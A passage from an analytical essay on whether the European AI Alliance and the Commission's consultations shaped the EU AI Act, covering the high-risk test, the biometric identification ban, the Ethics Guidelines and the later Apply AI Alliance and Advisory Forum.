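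The Commission's pages about the consultation itself give a different impression. The page that invited comments, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2020), reports over 1,200 responses to an online questionnaire "as well as written input", and does not mention the Alliance. The results page, which has the same main title, describes an "online survey". One surviving reply, from the app developers' association ACT (2020), is a printout from EUSurvey, the survey tool that the Commission uses for all kinds of consultations.

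If the questionnaire alone drew more than 1,200 responses, fewer than 15 of the 1,215 contributions came by another route. The Alliance may well have told its members about the questionnaire, and some of them surely filled it in. But the Commission has not published how many respondents were members, and people did not need to be members to reply. The Alliance may deserve some credit for publicity, but there is no good evidence that it collected the answers.

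### What the 2020 assembly added

The Alliance's clearest contribution at this stage was its online assembly in October 2020, where the Commission discussed the results with invited speakers and an audience. The event report gives the audience's views on two questions that the Commission had to settle in the Act.

Most voters said regulation should not be limited to high-risk AI, but the Commission's 2021 proposal mostly was. It imposed heavy duties only on high-risk AI, though it also banned a few practices and required some transparency from certain other systems.

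Most voters also agreed that a system for choosing whom to invite to a job interview is high-risk, and the proposal does treat such systems that way. But the Commission already held this view. The White Paper had said that AI used in recruitment should always count as high-risk. According to the European Commission report, Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, had also told the same session that humans must take decisions such as selecting someone for a job.

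The Alliance more plausibly influenced the test for high risk. Under the White Paper's two-step test, an AI system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a risky way. At the assembly, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst argued that the use matters more than the sector, since software that selects job applicants poses similar risks in any industry. Andrea Renda of CEPS and Eirini Zafeiratou of Amazon also preferred to look at uses. In the proposal, the Commission dropped the sector test and listed uses and products instead.

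Others besides the speakers at the assembly also made this argument. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analysed 408 position papers from the White Paper consultation. At least 19 called the two-step approach inadequate, and at least five opposed a sectoral approach. More broadly, at least 74 found the definition of high risk unclear or in need of improvement. The Commission could therefore have changed its mind without the assembly. Several of the session's speakers also had other ways to reach the Commission, as Renda, Ursula Pachl and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had been members of the expert group.

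### One issue from the responses to the law

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, for example by comparing live camera footage with a police watch list. Its use in public spaces was already disputed before the consultation began, and it was among the most disputed subjects in the consultation itself.

In January 2020 the Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public spaces. Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* reported that a later draft of the White Paper dropped the ban and instead called for "clear criteria" for mass surveillance with biometric data.

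The people who then answered the questionnaire were more worried than that draft suggests:

- 28% supported a general ban in public spaces.
- 29% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems there.
- 20% wanted more requirements or conditions.

Of the 408 position papers, 93 mentioned the subject. At least 19 asked for a ban, seven for a moratorium and 19 for tight conditions. Almost half of the papers in favour of a ban came from NGOs, whereas only one of the 34 businesses that raised the subject wanted a ban.

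In September 2020, a Commission official publicly cited the 28% figure, and Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban* presented this as a sign that a ban was possible again. The assembly held a workshop on the subject the following month. Ella Jakubowska, from the digital rights network EDRi, called for explicit prohibitions and gave examples of abuse, including police monitoring of protests. Christoph Busch, a researcher in biometrics, opposed prohibitions and preferred to rely on existing law and technical standards. The head of a Spanish facial recognition company was also on the panel.

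In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for purposes such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban would not cover searches of recorded footage, or use by shops and other private organisations, although such systems would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

Rugani connects the prohibition to the doubts that respondents had expressed. The order of events gives him some support, since the Commission had dropped the idea of a ban before the consultation and proposed a limited one afterwards. The hundreds of replies expressing concern are a plausible reason for the change.

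A match between replies and a law is weak evidence of influence. The Commission had thought of a ban before anyone replied, and digital rights groups were campaigning for one outside the consultation. The replies were also so varied that almost any proposal would have matched some of them. A complete ban would have satisfied the 28%, strict conditions would have suited the 20%, and a ban with exceptions would have partly satisfied both. Only proposing no new rules would clearly have gone against the replies.

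Better evidence would be an internal draft that changed shortly after officials read a particular submission, or an official's statement that a particular argument had persuaded them. Neither seems to be public for this issue. Even if the consultation did cause the change, the questionnaire was open to everyone, so the Alliance's share of the influence would still be unknown.

The text also changed after it left the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit all live and most retrospective biometric identification in public spaces, according to a campaign statement published by EUbusiness. Governments resisted, and the final Act returned to a ban on live police use with exceptions, and set conditions for searches of recorded material. Any comparison between a 2020 comment and the 2024 law therefore has to account for three years of bargaining.

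### The indirect route through the Ethics Guidelines

The case that the Alliance influenced the Act is stronger if the influence came through the Ethics Guidelines. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which sets out the reasons for the proposed Act, describes a process that began with the consultation on the guidelines and the pilot of the assessment list. The White Paper then developed the approach. The Commission later published an early outline of the planned law and received more than 130 comments on its general consultation site. Officials also held workshops.

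In the memorandum to the proposal, the Commission says that the duties for high-risk AI derive from the guidelines. Matching the guidelines' seven requirements with those duties by subject gives the following picture:

| Requirement in the Ethics Guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk AI in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
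| Privacy and data governance | Data governance |
| Transparency | Information for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No general duty; voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Technical documentation and record-keeping |

Six of the seven requirements have a recognisable counterpart among the binding duties for high-risk AI, though privacy was mostly left to the GDPR. The exception is societal and environmental wellbeing, the only requirement the experts added after the 2018–19 consultation and the clearest addition to come from it. The White Paper had already left it out of its list of possible duties before the second consultation began.

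The other six were already in the experts' first draft in some form. Commenters helped to improve them, and their support may have made it easier for the Commission to turn them into law. Human oversight, for example, was the proposed duty mentioned most often in the position papers, with 109 mentions. But the experts, the Commission, the Parliament and the governments all had a say between a comment on the guidelines and an article of the Act, so a contributor would find it very hard to show that their own words reached the final text.

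There is even less evidence that forum posts influenced the AI Act. In its account of the preparatory work, the Impact Assessment counts submissions, organisations and comments on particular documents, but doesn't mention discussions on the Alliance. A post may still have given an official an idea, but there seems to be no documented example.

### Which positions survived into the final Act

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, tries to measure how the consultation compares with the finished law. A thesis deserves less weight than a published study, but few others have attempted the comparison.

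Lake started with 440 position papers and kept the 326 that were long enough and in a suitable language. He wrote rules that assigned sentences containing particular wording to themes, such as fundamental rights or innovation. About 9% of sentences matched a rule. He then sorted the papers into six groups by their themes and calculated how closely each group's profile resembled the White Paper and the 2024 Act.

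From the first document to the second, similarity fell least for groups that had written mainly about regulatory design, standards and oversight, and most for groups focused on industry and innovation. The group focused on rights came in between. Rights arguments lasted best when they could be turned into a prohibition or a procedure. Lake concludes that lawmaking filters out claims that are hard to write as enforceable duties, whoever makes them.

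That is plausible, and useful advice for anyone who answers a consultation. But part of the result follows from the type of document. A law has to specify who supervises whom, so it will resemble papers about supervision even if no official has read them. The method also measures how much space a theme gets, which is a poor guide to who won. A company's similarity on "innovation" could fall even if the company got the one exemption it wanted. Lake says that similarity does not show influence. He also says the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but he compared only the White Paper and the final Act, so his data can't show that.

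### What the Alliance did from 2021 to 2025

After the expert group finished in 2020, members could still share good practice on the site, but events became the most visible part of the Alliance's work. Besides the assemblies, the Alliance contributed to a conference at Expo Dubai in March 2022, where the Commission presented its AI policy to an international audience. Another event, in June 2022, launched Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Both events mainly served to explain or promote policy that the Commission had already proposed.

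Meanwhile, consultations on the details of the Act ran through separate questionnaires. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to apply the Act, organised several of them:

- **Definition of AI and prohibited practices.** The European Commission (2025) consultation paper invited businesses, authorities, academics, trade unions, civil society and the general public to reply.
- **High-risk classification.** This consultation opened in June 2025 for six weeks, according to Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*.
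- **Reporting of serious incidents.** The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* (2025) ran from 26 September to 7 November and was available only in English.

In these consultations the Commission asked for precise answers about legal terms, and few members of the public replied. The first had 88 questions and drew nearly 400 replies. Industry sent 47.2% of them and citizens 5.74%, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. That is about 23 citizens, compared with 406 individuals in the White Paper consultation. A well-run forum could have helped by explaining the questions in plain language and collecting short answers from people who had no lawyer to write a long one. The Commission doesn't appear to have used the Alliance for this.

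### The Apply AI Alliance

In October 2025 the Commission replaced the Alliance as part of its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more companies and public services to use AI. The Apply AI Alliance has several layers, and they are not equally open:

1. Anyone interested can join the community platform on Futurium, much as before.
2. Organisations can apply for a place in a stakeholder catalogue, but only if they have their headquarters in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland.
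3. The Commission holds workshops on particular sectors, for which participants need an invitation.
4. The AI Office connects the forum to the Commission's policy work.
5. Annual gatherings bring the wider community together.

OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce both submitted position papers in 2020, but the headquarters rule would keep both out of the catalogue today. Individual citizens can't enter it either, since it lists organisations. Citizens can still post on the platform, but a hospital or manufacturer at a sector workshop can tell officials what it needs much more directly. This makes some sense for a policy about adoption, because the Commission wants to hear from organisations that might buy or build the systems.

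The new forum's activity in 2026 is hard to measure because the tag counts from its site include the old Alliance's posts. Consultation on the Act has continued elsewhere. The AI Office held workshops on high-risk AI in December 2025 and sent out a follow-up questionnaire. It then opened a second written consultation, on draft guidelines, which the European Commission describes in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems*.

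### Rugani's proposal and the Advisory Forum

In 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, Rugani suggested making the Alliance a permanent channel for dialogue between the EU institutions and the people affected by AI policy. Under his proposal, once the Act was adopted, members would help decide which AI systems the EU should prohibit and which it should regulate tightly as high-risk.

Such a forum would have had regular work. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changes. A standing discussion could collect cases between reviews, for instance from people harmed by an unlisted system. Rugani does not explain how officials would weigh conflicting comments or whether they would have to answer them, and the old Alliance had the same gaps.

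The Apply AI Alliance has no closing date, but its main subject is how to get AI into use. A member could raise a possible prohibition there, but the forum has no built-in way to pass that comment on to the annual review.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum is closer to Rugani's idea in subject but further from it in membership. The Act created it to advise the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can prepare opinions and recommendations when either asks, and must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Its advice therefore has a definite recipient, which posts on the Alliance's online forum lacked after 2020.

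The Commission chooses the members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, apart from a few permanent seats for EU agencies and standards bodies. It appointed them in June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, has criticised the forum's balance. Critics made a similar complaint about the expert group in 2018, but organisations without a seat in that group could at least comment on a platform that the experts were supposed to read. The Advisory Forum has no equivalent platform.
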